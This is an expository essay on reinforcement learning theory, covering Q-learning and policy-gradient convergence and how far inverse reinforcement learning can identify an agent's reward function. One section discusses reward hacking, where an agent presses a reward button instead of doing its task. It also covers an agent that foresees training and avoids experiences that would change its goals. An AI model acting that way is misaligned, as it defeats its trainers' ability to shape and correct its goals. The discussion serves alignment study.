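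Q-learning may also fail without a separate entry for each action. Suppose an engineer stores a single number w and uses w as the value of stepping right from cell 2, 2w as the value of stepping right from cell 3, and 0 for the steps left. Each update moves w by α times the error times the coefficient of w in the value being updated, which is 1 or 2. If the agent takes the two steps right equally often, w settles at 0.625, which gives values of 0.625 and 1.25 instead of the correct 0.9 and 1. If it takes the step from cell 2 more than five times as often as the step from cell 3, w grows without limit. The agent still tries every action infinitely often and α still shrinks, but an update to one value now changes the other.

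### Recovering the reward from the table

The first section recovered the coin reward from the finished table by subtraction. In general, the expected reward for an action is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · expected value of [ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

This formula also applies to unfinished tables. With the transitions and discount rate fixed, any table of numbers is the optimal Q-function for exactly one set of expected rewards. After one sweep, the table above has 0 for stepping right from cell 2 and 1 for the best action in cell 3, so the implied reward for stepping right from cell 2 is 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. The table then matches a goal of reaching the coin with a penalty of 0.9 for that step. After two sweeps that penalty is gone, and the table implies a penalty of 0.81 for going back from cell 3. After three sweeps, the only remaining reward is for reaching the coin.

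The convergence theorem therefore also shows that the learned goal converges to the training objective. If every entry in the table is within ε of Q*, every recovered reward is within (1 + γ)ε of the expected training reward. In the four-cell example, a table accurate to within 0.01 gives rewards accurate to within 0.019.

On the slippery floor, the correct entries are about 0.955 for stepping right from cell 3 and 0.859 for stepping right from cell 2. The subtraction gives 0.955 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.859, or 0.8. That is the correct average reward, but it would be the same whether the agent earned 1 for reaching the coin or 4 for sliding back. Skalse and colleagues proved that a Q-function determines the reward up to S′-redistribution, so this is the only ambiguity. The same holds for the Q-function of any known policy, if the formula uses that policy's average over next actions instead of the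 maximum.

The observer needs to know the discount rate and which policy the values describe. Someone who takes the discount rate to be 0.5 would calculate a nonexistent reward of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for stepping right from cell 2, and might conclude that the agent is rewarded for moving. Someone who applies the maximum to a table learned while the agent chose its moves by coin flip would find a penalty of about 0.34 for the same step, which doesn't exist either.

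### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods skip the Q-table and adjust the policy itself to raise the expected return. In the tabular version the agent stores a preference θ(s, a) for each action in each state, and a softmax turns preferences into probabilities by making each action's probability proportional to e^θ(s, a). Training repeatedly moves the preferences up the gradient of the expected return J, which is

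∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s, and π(a|s) is its probability of taking action a there. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better that action is than the policy's average in that state. An update barely reinforces an excellent action if the agent seldom reaches the state or seldom takes the action.

The return is not a concave function of the preferences, so gradient ascent could stop at a poor policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved that gradient ascent on a softmax table converges to the optimal return if the gradients are exact and every state has a positive chance of being the starting state. The proof is awkward because the best policy in the four cells goes right with probability 1, and a softmax approaches that probability only as the gap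 between preferences grows to infinity.

In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that after t updates the policy's return falls short of the maximum by at most a constant divided by t. They also proved that the method cannot converge faster than this 1/t rate. For a single state with K actions, equal starting probabilities and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 5K²/t. With three actions, 4,500 updates guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01.

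The constant can be much worse from other starting points. In one of their examples, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy initially takes them with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The first update raises the preference for the second action more than four times as much as that for the best one, because the agent takes the second action five times as often. As the second action becomes more likely, the average reward approaches 0.9, and the best action's advantage over that average shrinks to about 0.1. Learning is much faster if the first two initial probabilities are swapped.

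A common remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to the objective. Mei and colleagues proved that the policy then converges exponentially fast, but to the best policy for the altered objective. With two actions worth 1 and 0.9 and a bonus weight of 0.1, that policy takes the worse action 27% of the time. To make it maximise the original reward, the designer has to reduce the bonus weight to zero.

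Convergence in the limit can also take too long to matter. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed MDPs with at most three actions per state in which softmax policy gradient needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. In this formula η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The algorithm has exact gradients, starts in every state with equal chance and begins with a uniform policy, so poor exploration is not to blame. The states that matter form a chain, and each takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if the first two states took 1,000 updates, the third would take about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

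The natural policy gradient avoids this by rescaling each update, which in the tabular case removes the factors d(s) and π(a|s). Agarwal and colleagues showed that it gets within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states there are. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 updates. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why practical algorithms derived from it, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), work better than plain policy gradients.

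PPO does not follow the exact gradient either. The exact gradient discounts later visits to a state, whereas most implementations sample uniformly from a buffer of the agent's recent experience. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that with tables this bias does not prevent convergence to the optimal return, though it does change the speed. If each state has a single best action, the long-run ratio of the biased method's error to the unbiased method's is the average, over states, of the discounted share of time in that state divided by the undiscounted share. A ratio below 1 means that the bias speeds up learning. For the four cells, this ratio implies that the biased method's error is about 0.9% larger, although they fall just outside the theorem because it requires every policy to finish its episodes eventually.

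The guarantee is much weaker without tables. Wang and colleagues showed that the biased method keeps returning to points where the true gradient is small, with a bound on the gradient that tightens as γ approaches 1. However, the gradient can also be small at a bad policy.

### Sharing features between actions

Larger problems need models with fewer parameters than actions. In a linear model, each action has a list of features, and its preference is a weighted sum of them. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, showed that in a single state with several actions, how well such sums can approximate the rewards doesn't determine whether training succeeds.

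Two examples each have four actions, with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and two features per action. In the first, weights w₁ and w₂ give the actions preferences of −2w₂, −w₁, w₂ and 2w₁. Setting both weights to −1 gives 2, 1, −1 and −2, which is the same order as the rewards, and softmax policy gradient finds the best action from any starting point. The second example swaps the features of the second and third actions, so the preferences are −2w₂, w₂, −w₁ and 2w₁. Ranking the first action above the second requires a negative w₂, and ranking the third above the fourth requires a negative w₁. But then the third action ranks above the second, so no weights reproduce the order of the rewards. From the starting point tested, softmax policy gradient converged to the action with reward 8. The approximation errors in the two examples are almost the same, at 14.2 and 14.3.

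Softmax policy gradient provably always succeeds if some choice of weights ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards and each action's feature vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other action's. The natural policy gradient succeeds from every starting point exactly when the least-squares fit to the rewards ranks the best action first. The natural gradient finds the best action in the swapped example but fails in another example where the softmax method succeeds. With the same reward and features, the choice of update rule alone can therefore determine which action the trained agent prefers. Whether similar conditions hold for general MDPs remains open.

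### Does a reward-maximising agent seek reward?

The convergence theorems compare a policy's return with the returns of other policies, so they address whether the policy is optimal for R. That can be true whatever happens inside the agent. Whether the agent represents R depends on its internals. A finished Q-table does represent R, up to S′-redistribution, but a softmax table ends up encoding only the policy "always right", which is equally optimal for a reward for reaching the coin and a penalty for moving left. Whether the agent seeks R depends on what it would do if reward were separated from the things that usually come with it.

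In *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about model-free policy gradients, Turner (2022) argued that trained neural networks generally will not seek reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Such an agent does not have to represent reward explicitly.

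We can apply this test to the four cells by adding a button in cell 1 that gives a reward of 10 when the agent enters. If the task is to fetch the coin, pressing the button earns reward without doing the task. A Q-learner that meets the theorem's conditions will learn that stepping left is worth 10 in cell 2 and 9 in cell 3. It will press the button from either cell, which makes it a reward optimizer by Turner's definition.

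But an agent may start with a table of zeros, find the coin first and from then on always take the action with the highest entry. It then never visits cell 1, so its entry for stepping left from cell 2 stays at 0. The subtraction gives a reward of 1 for the coin and 0 for the button. The learned goal provably differs from the training reward here because the agent never gathered the experience that would have made them equal.

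Turner gives the example of a drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that meets the theorem's conditions would eventually send the agent to take it. Real agents don't explore like that, because any AI that tried every action at least once "would quickly kill itself". Turner concluded that the convergence theorems don't apply "even in spirit". For policy gradients, the assumption of exact gradients takes the place of exploration. The exact formula includes the advantage of every action, even one the agent has never tried, but a practical algorithm has to estimate advantages from the agent's experience.

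This objection invalidates a proof that agents will seek reward, but it doesn't prove that they won't. To argue that they won't, Turner relied on an account of training in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot receives reward for putting away rubbish, its network was probably processing the rubbish and the bin at the time, so training strengthens those computations rather than any about reward. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't show that they will seek it, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as the colour red did in the mazes with red doors.

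The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment under the essay. He expected that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it predicts will be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will select for doing so. In his view, incomplete exploration would plausibly produce a task-seeking agent only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden made a similar point about training on human ratings, where an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will earn the highest rating.

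Steve Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. Early in training, reward and task completion may coincide closely enough for an agent to start to want either or both. If it wants to complete the task and can foresee how training would change it, it may avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward. Christiano's argument looks stronger when reward and task completion often differ in ordinary training, since the updates then keep favouring whichever agent predicts reward better. It looks weaker when they differ only in rare situations that the agent can avoid, such as having access to the button.

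Whether a policy still maximises reward after training can also depend on memory. In a two-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and two possible actions, a network without memory learns to pull left if the left arm always gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0. If the rewards are swapped after training and the network's parameters are no longer updated, it will keep pulling left and getting 0, because it can't remember the rewards it receives. It does this even though it maximised reward during training.

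Suppose a network has memory, receives its own past payouts as input, and is trained on ten-pull episodes in which one of two arms, chosen at random at the start, pays. Without memory, no policy averages more than 5 payouts per episode. A network that tries one arm, stays if it pays and switches if it doesn't averages 9.5. Even with the network's parameters frozen, this rule recovers after one unpaid pull if the paying arm changes mid-episode. Memory alone would not produce the rule, because if the left arm paid in every training episode, the network could ignore its payouts and still get a perfect score.

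A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* described such results as basic reinforcement-learning theory, since an agent that cannot see which arm is best has to base its choices on its history. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested networks with memory on bandit and prediction tasks. They found that the networks behaved much like ideal agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and had similarly structured internal computations.

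A network of this kind tracks reward in the sense that its payouts determine what it does next. Whether it seeks reward in Turner's sense is harder to tell, because in a bandit the task consists only of getting reward. If a lamp had lit up at every payout during training, a network that followed the lamp would have scored as well as one that followed the payouts. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to make the lamp light up for one arm while the other arm gives the payout.

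## What can behaviour in one environment reveal about an agent's reward function?

An observer of a trained network or an animal usually has no Q-table to read and must infer the reward function from behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Even if the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount rate, and has watched long enough to know the policy exactly, many reward functions fit the behaviour. The number that fit depends on how the agent turns rewards into choices.

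### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* presents their result for rewards that depend only on the state. Label the actions so that the policy takes action a₁ everywhere, and write P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a and R for the list of rewards. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a, every entry of

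(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R

is at least zero. The part (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would.

In the four cells, let R₁ to R₄ be the rewards for entering each cell, and suppose the agent always goes right. The condition becomes

- in cell 2: R₃ + 0.9R₄ ≥ R₁
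- in cell 3: R₄ ≥ R₂ + 0.9R₃ + 0.81R₄.

The coin reward satisfies both inequalities, since 0.9 is more than 0 and 1 is more than 0.81. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, because 0 ≥ 0. It fits any behaviour in any environment, since every policy earns zero and is therefore optimal. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one rules out the zero reward. But as the blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, rewards arbitrarily close to zero remain, such as a reward of one millionth for the coin.

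To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell's method favours those that make the best action beat the next best by a wide margin, and subtracts a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards so that few of them are nonzero. In the four cells, the two margins add up to 1.09R₄ + 0.1R₃ − R₂ − R₁. Suppose every reward must lie between −1 and 1. If λ is between 1 and 1.09, only R₄ can add more than the penalty subtracts, so the method returns exactly the coin reward. With λ = 0.5 it also returns −1 for entering cell 1 or cell 2, and with λ = 1.2 it returns zero everywhere. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the differences come only from the choice of λ.

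Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly how ambiguous the reward remains when it may also depend on the action and the next state. An optimal policy that sometimes takes each optimal action determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations, which are changes to the reward that keep the same actions optimal in every state. If each of the four steps has its own reward, the policy "always right" gives only two inequalities, one per cell, and both the coin reward and a penalty for going left satisfy them.

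An observer who sees only episodes, not the whole policy, learns less because an optimal agent may never visit some states. Suppose every episode starts in cell 3 and the agent always steps onto the coin. Cell 1 could then hold a button worth 1.1, more than the coin, because walking there from cell 3 would be worth only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. But the observer can rule out a button worth 10, since the agent would have walked to it instead.

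### What noise adds

Many IRL methods assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ*(s, a)), where β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches optimal behaviour.

In the four cells with the coin reward, stepping right is better by 0.9 in cell 2 and by 0.19 in cell 3. At β = 2 the agent goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.8)) = 0.86 in cell 2 and 1/(1 + e^(−0.38)) = 0.59 in cell 3. An observer who knows β can recover the gaps of 0.9 and 0.19 by dividing the log-odds of going right by β.

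Those gaps are two equations for four unknown rewards. Let v₂ and v₃ be the values of the two middle cells under the best possible play. Since right is the better step in both, its Q-value equals the value of the cell, and the Q-value of the step left is lower by the gap. Subtracting the discounted value of the next cell gives the rewards:

- from 2 to 3: v₂ − 0.9v₃
- from 2 to 1: v₂ − 0.9
- from 3 to 4: v₃
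- from 3 to 2: v₃ − 0.19 − 0.9v₂

Any choice of v₂ and v₃ produces exactly the same behaviour.

| Step | v₂ = 0.9, v₃ = 1 | v₂ = 0.9, v₃ = 0 | v₂ = 0, v₃ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.19 |
| 3 → 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is the coin reward. In the second, the agent is rewarded for entering cell 3, penalised for stepping back out and gets nothing for the coin. In the third, it is penalised only for going left, and the penalty is larger in cell 2. The three reward functions differ by potential shaping, so they rank all policies in the four cells identically.

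Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. A Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

The same theorem covers maximum-causal-entropy policies, which are the best policies under entropy regularisation. This regularisation adds a bonus at each step, equal to a weight λ times the entropy of the agent's choice, and the agent plans ahead for both bonuses and rewards. (This λ corresponds to 1/β and is unrelated to Ng and Russell's penalty.) Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived the ambiguity for these agents when rewards depend only on the state and action.

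Their derivation is short. If V(s) is the best achievable total of rewards and bonuses from state s, and Q(s, a) is the same total after taking action a, the optimal policy satisfies

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of V(s′), the reward must be

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · expected value of V(s′).

The policy determines the first term but leaves V unknown. Cao and colleagues proved that any function v on states can take its place. Let g(s) be the true value function for the resulting reward minus v, divided by λ. The equations imply that the lowest value of g is at least γ times an average of values of g, and so at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the lowest value cannot be negative. A similar argument shows that the highest cannot be positive, so g is zero everywhere and v is the true value function.

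Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers. That leaves |S| degrees of freedom, one for each state. In the four-cell example, the agent acts in two states with two actions each, so there are four unknown rewards and two independent probabilities, which leaves v₂ and v₃ free. If rewards may also depend on the next state, there are more unknowns, but S′-redistribution accounts for all the extra ones.

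Cao and colleagues therefore warned about a popular family of maximum-entropy methods. These methods in effect make v the same in every state, which amounts to assuming that the agent cares only about immediate reward.

### Why mistakes are informative

The zero reward no longer fits, because under it a Boltzmann-rational agent would step right half the time, not 86% of the time. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this point for maximum-entropy agents, and argues that the usual example of a constant reward has given a false impression that rewards are never identifiable.

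Noise also makes it possible to distinguish goals that perfect agents would pursue identically. Under the penalty of −1 for each step left, the gap is 1 in both cells, so at β = 2 the agent goes right 88% of the time in each. An agent that wants the coin goes right only 59% of the time in cell 3, because turning back there just delays the coin. After 20 visits to cell 3 by the coin-seeking agent, the evidence would typically favour the coin over the penalty by about 200 to 1.

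As with the noisy judge who compares stretches of behaviour, the observer can use error rates to infer how much better one action is than another. But this becomes harder as the agent improves, because it makes fewer errors. At β = 20, the coin-seeking agent goes left from cell 2 about once in 66 million visits, so in practice the observer would learn only that going left there is much worse, not how much worse.

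The observer also needs the right formula to infer stakes from error rates. If the observer thinks that β is 1 when it is 2, every inferred gap doubles, which only changes the scale. Other mistakes about how the agent chooses cause more serious errors.

### When the planner is unknown

An observer who knew nothing about how the agent chooses its actions would have to infer this as well as the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between rewards and behaviour a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer has to find the planner and the reward function that together produced the policy.

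Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour rules out no reward function at all. For any reward function and any policy, some planner turns one into the other, since a planner may ignore its input and always return the same policy. "Always right" in the four cells has several such explanations:

- a perfect planner with the coin reward
- a planner that returns "always right" whatever the reward, with a reward of zero
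- a greedy planner that considers only the next step, with a reward of 1 for each step right
- a planner that minimises its return, with a reward of −1 for the coin.

The last pair describes an agent that wants to avoid the coin and is as bad as possible at doing so. An observer who wants to help the agent has to know which pair is right, because the last one calls for keeping the agent away from the coin. Armstrong and Mindermann used an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the observer follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

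Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, as scientists routinely do when theories fit the same data, does not help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Given the simplest pair that fits the policy, a slightly longer program can run that planner on that reward to get the policy, then output a planner that always returns this policy, along with a reward of zero. This empty explanation is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest one. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few lines, so the agent that hates the coin, though implausible, is about as simple as the one that loves it.

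This depends on using a programming language in which these operations are short, and one could design an artificial language that favours the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for humans the true pair is much more complex than the empty ones. Their evidence includes the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. The effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a human planner would have to specify how much stronger, along with similar details for every other bias.

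People do infer one another's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. Watching the agent in more environments need not remove this ambiguity, since a planner that ignores its reward can be defined to produce any behaviour there too. Looking inside the agent might remove it, because an observer who can read the program does not have to infer the planner from behaviour. For example, a Q-learner's planner is the rule of taking the action with the highest entry in its table.

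### When the model is slightly wrong

In practice, observers assume a planner that they expect to be roughly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors in this assumption are harmless. Suppose the observer assumes that the agent uses planner f, but it really uses planner g. The observer infers a reward function that would produce the observed policy under f. The assumption is robust to g if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one by the observer's chosen standard.

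Assuming Boltzmann-rationality is quite safe if the observer only needs the right optimal policies, because it recovers them for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose an agent wants the coin but takes the better step 70% of the time in both cells, however much the choice matters. An observer who assumes β = 2 infers a gap of 0.42 in each cell, which correctly makes "always right" the best policy. But a dislike of going left would produce equal gaps, so the observer mistakes an agent that wants the coin for one that avoids going left.

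To infer the correct ranking of all policies, an observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational must be right about that, and may be wrong only about the value of β. Similarly, an observer who assumes a maximum-causal-entropy agent may be wrong only about the weight on the entropy bonus. If the observer assumes the agent is perfectly optimal, that assumption must be exactly right.

Confusing Boltzmann-rational agents with maximum-causal-entropy agents can reverse the conclusion drawn from their behaviour. Consider a maximum-causal-entropy agent whose reward function favours the coin, with λ = 0.5 and a bonus that stops when the episode ends. In cell 3 it steps right only 39% of the time, because continuing the episode lets it collect more bonuses. In cell 2 it steps right 93% of the time. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational would conclude that the best action is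 right in cell 2 and left in cell 3, so that the agent would ideally move back and forth between the two cells forever.

Errors about the environment are worse. Skalse and Abate proved that none of these models guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount rate or the wrong transition probabilities, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Suppose the observer of the Boltzmann-rational agent with gaps of 0.9 and 0.19 believes that γ is 0.5, but knows that the coin is worth 1 and that entering cell 1 is worth 0. The step from cell 2 to cell 3 then appears to earn 0.4, as it did when the observer misread the Q-table, and the step back appears to earn 0.36. If someone trains a new agent on these rewards with the correct γ of 0.9, the best policy is to shuttle between cells 2 and 3 forever, which is worth about 3.8 from cell 3, compared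 with 1 for taking the coin.

With the same two rewards known, guessing γ = 0.8 would still have led to the right policy. Without that knowledge, even a guess of 0.89 doesn't guarantee the right policy. Under that guess, the behaviour also fits rewards of 11 for the coin, 10.1 for entering cell 1, 1.21 for stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 and 1.02 for stepping back, and at γ = 0.9 shuttling is best under these rewards too. This happens because shaping is harmless only at the discount rate used to calculate it. Behaviour never rules out shaping, so an observer with the wrong γ cannot rule out harmful changes to the reward.

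Skalse and Abate found this surprising because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. They noted that the result requires exactly the right optimal policies, so a small error might still leave the inferred reward nearly right. They also noted that the result can fail when the observer knows something about the reward in advance. For instance, if only one transition carries reward, the discount rate does not affect which policies are optimal.

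Skalse and Abate later measured the size of these errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), and concluded that a very mild error in the assumed model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. This has some experimental support. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate's synthesis of their results, reports that Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in practice, and that more accurate models reduce them.

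Even a correct model of how people make decisions may not reveal enough about their rewards. Psychological evidence suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t) instead of the exponential γ^t. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with someone deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefits one step after that. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they sign up. Once they are a member, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise. Only exponential discounting avoids such reversals. Skalse and Abate proved that for agents with any other kind of discounting, IRL generally cannot infer enough about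 the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

### Finite data and continuous worlds

So far the observer has known the policy exactly. If the observer has to estimate it from a limited number of observations, the inferred gaps are uncertain. In the four cells at β = 2, the estimate of the 0.19 gap has a standard error of about 0.10 after 100 visits to cell 3 and 0.05 after 400. The squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of visits.

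Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a standard IRL method achieves this rate much more generally. Their agents receive an entropy bonus and act for a fixed number of steps, and the reward is linear in known features. With n observed episodes, the squared error in the feature weights falls as 1/n. The mismatch between the episodes that the inferred reward predicts and those the agent produces exceeds the mismatch under the best weights by an amount that also falls as 1/n. Earlier error bounds for IRL fell only as 1/√n, so halving them took four times as much data instead of twice as much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights, up to logarithmic factors, when transitions are deterministic and the assumed model is correct.

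More data reduces the noise, but it can't distinguish between sets of weights that produce the same behaviour. The theorem assumes that no two sets do, which rules out the free choice of v₂ and v₃. If the assumed model is wrong, the method still converges at the same rate, but to the best-fitting weights, which may not be the agent's own. When transitions are random, it is still an open question whether any method can be both as accurate as possible and fast enough to compute.

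Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also extended the identifiability results from finite state and action spaces to a very general class that includes continuous ones, such as the positions of a robot's arm and the forces it applies.

### Does the agent have a goal at all?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) returns a reward function for any policy, even that of an inanimate object such as a brick. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask the prior question of how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing some goal predicts what it does. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

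Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, starts from a utility function U, which scores outcomes. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. In an MDP these are the maximum-causal-entropy policies π_β, with β ranging from minus infinity to infinity. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best of these policies, compared with guessing at random:

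MEG = max over β of the expected sum of [ log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|) ],

where the sum runs over the decisions that the observed agent makes.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

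Rescaling the utility does not change the score, and an agent scores zero for any utility that it can't affect. The score also does not depend on the sign of the utility, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, and the ambiguity between the coin-lover and the coin-hater remains. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

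When the goal is unknown, the observer can search a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where the agent must reach a goal square without the wind pushing it off a cliff. As they made the policy more random, its score fell towards zero for every utility function considered. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and used the best policy for each version. The score for the true reward fell because more policies would have done well on it. The highest score over all utility functions stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better. If the measure were used to find the agent's goal, it would return something narrower than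 the reward the policy was optimal for.

Ends are also hard to tell from means this way. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can influence an outcome only through an intermediate variable, its behaviour is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. In the four-cell example, the agent can get the coin only by entering cell 4, so its behaviour must be at least as goal-directed towards entering cell 4 as towards getting the coin.

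The score depends heavily on which variables the observer includes in the utility function. If the utility may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because a utility function can always reward the agent for doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. If the observer leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the environment, and may be intractable in large environments.

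Finally, the score covers only the situations the agent encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the first state and therefore spend their time in different places. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one environment may also predict it badly in another. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that intervening on the environment might separate true goals from ones that merely correlate with them, as moving the coin out of cell 4 would.

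## Can observing an agent in several environments identify its reward function?

Moving the coin out of cell 4 lets an observer distinguish an agent whose goal is the coin from one whose goal is cell 4. Each new environment can rule out some of the reward functions that fitted the behaviour so far, because the true one has to fit all the observations. Whether only one reward function remains depends on who picks the environments and what the reward is allowed to depend on.

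### When the observer chooses the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who can give the agent any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states. They assumed that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state it enters. No environment can then reveal the scale of the rewards or, in a process that never ends, a constant added to all of them, but neither changes which behaviour is optimal. They also excluded agents that are indifferent to everything, since a reward of zero fits any behaviour. They showed that the observer can remove the rest of the ambiguity by choosing which environments to observe the agent in.

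The procedure first identifies the best state. It sorts the states into pairs, and in each pair the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state. Its choice shows which state it prefers. One experiment tests all the pairs and halves the number of candidates, so 1,000 states need about 10 experiments. Finding the worst state takes about 10 more.

The second stage measures the states in between. The observer makes the best and worst states inescapable and gives the agent two options in every other state: stay there forever, or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, a state might be worth 0.3. At α = 0.5 the gamble is worth 0.5, so the agent takes it. At α = 0.75 the gamble is worth 0.25, so the agent stays. The observer can then infer that the state's value lies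 between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further experiment halves this interval for all the states at once, and after ten experiments in total it is about 0.001 wide. With d states and a permitted error of ε, the whole procedure takes a number of experiments proportional to log(d/ε). The gambles reveal the distances between values, which even perfect comparisons between fixed outcomes cannot do.

Few experimenters can send an agent from any state to any other, so Amin and Singh also considered an observer who must choose from a limited set of environments, such as mazes that differ only in their walls. Suppose an agent with a discount rate of 0.8 can settle on either of two rewarding squares, x, which is 11 steps away, or y, which is 4. If the agent goes to y, then y must be worth more than 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what x is worth. A simple rule is to choose the maze that is sure to eliminate the largest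 volume of candidate reward functions. Amin and Singh proved that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. It can't reveal more about the reward function than observing the agent in every available maze would.

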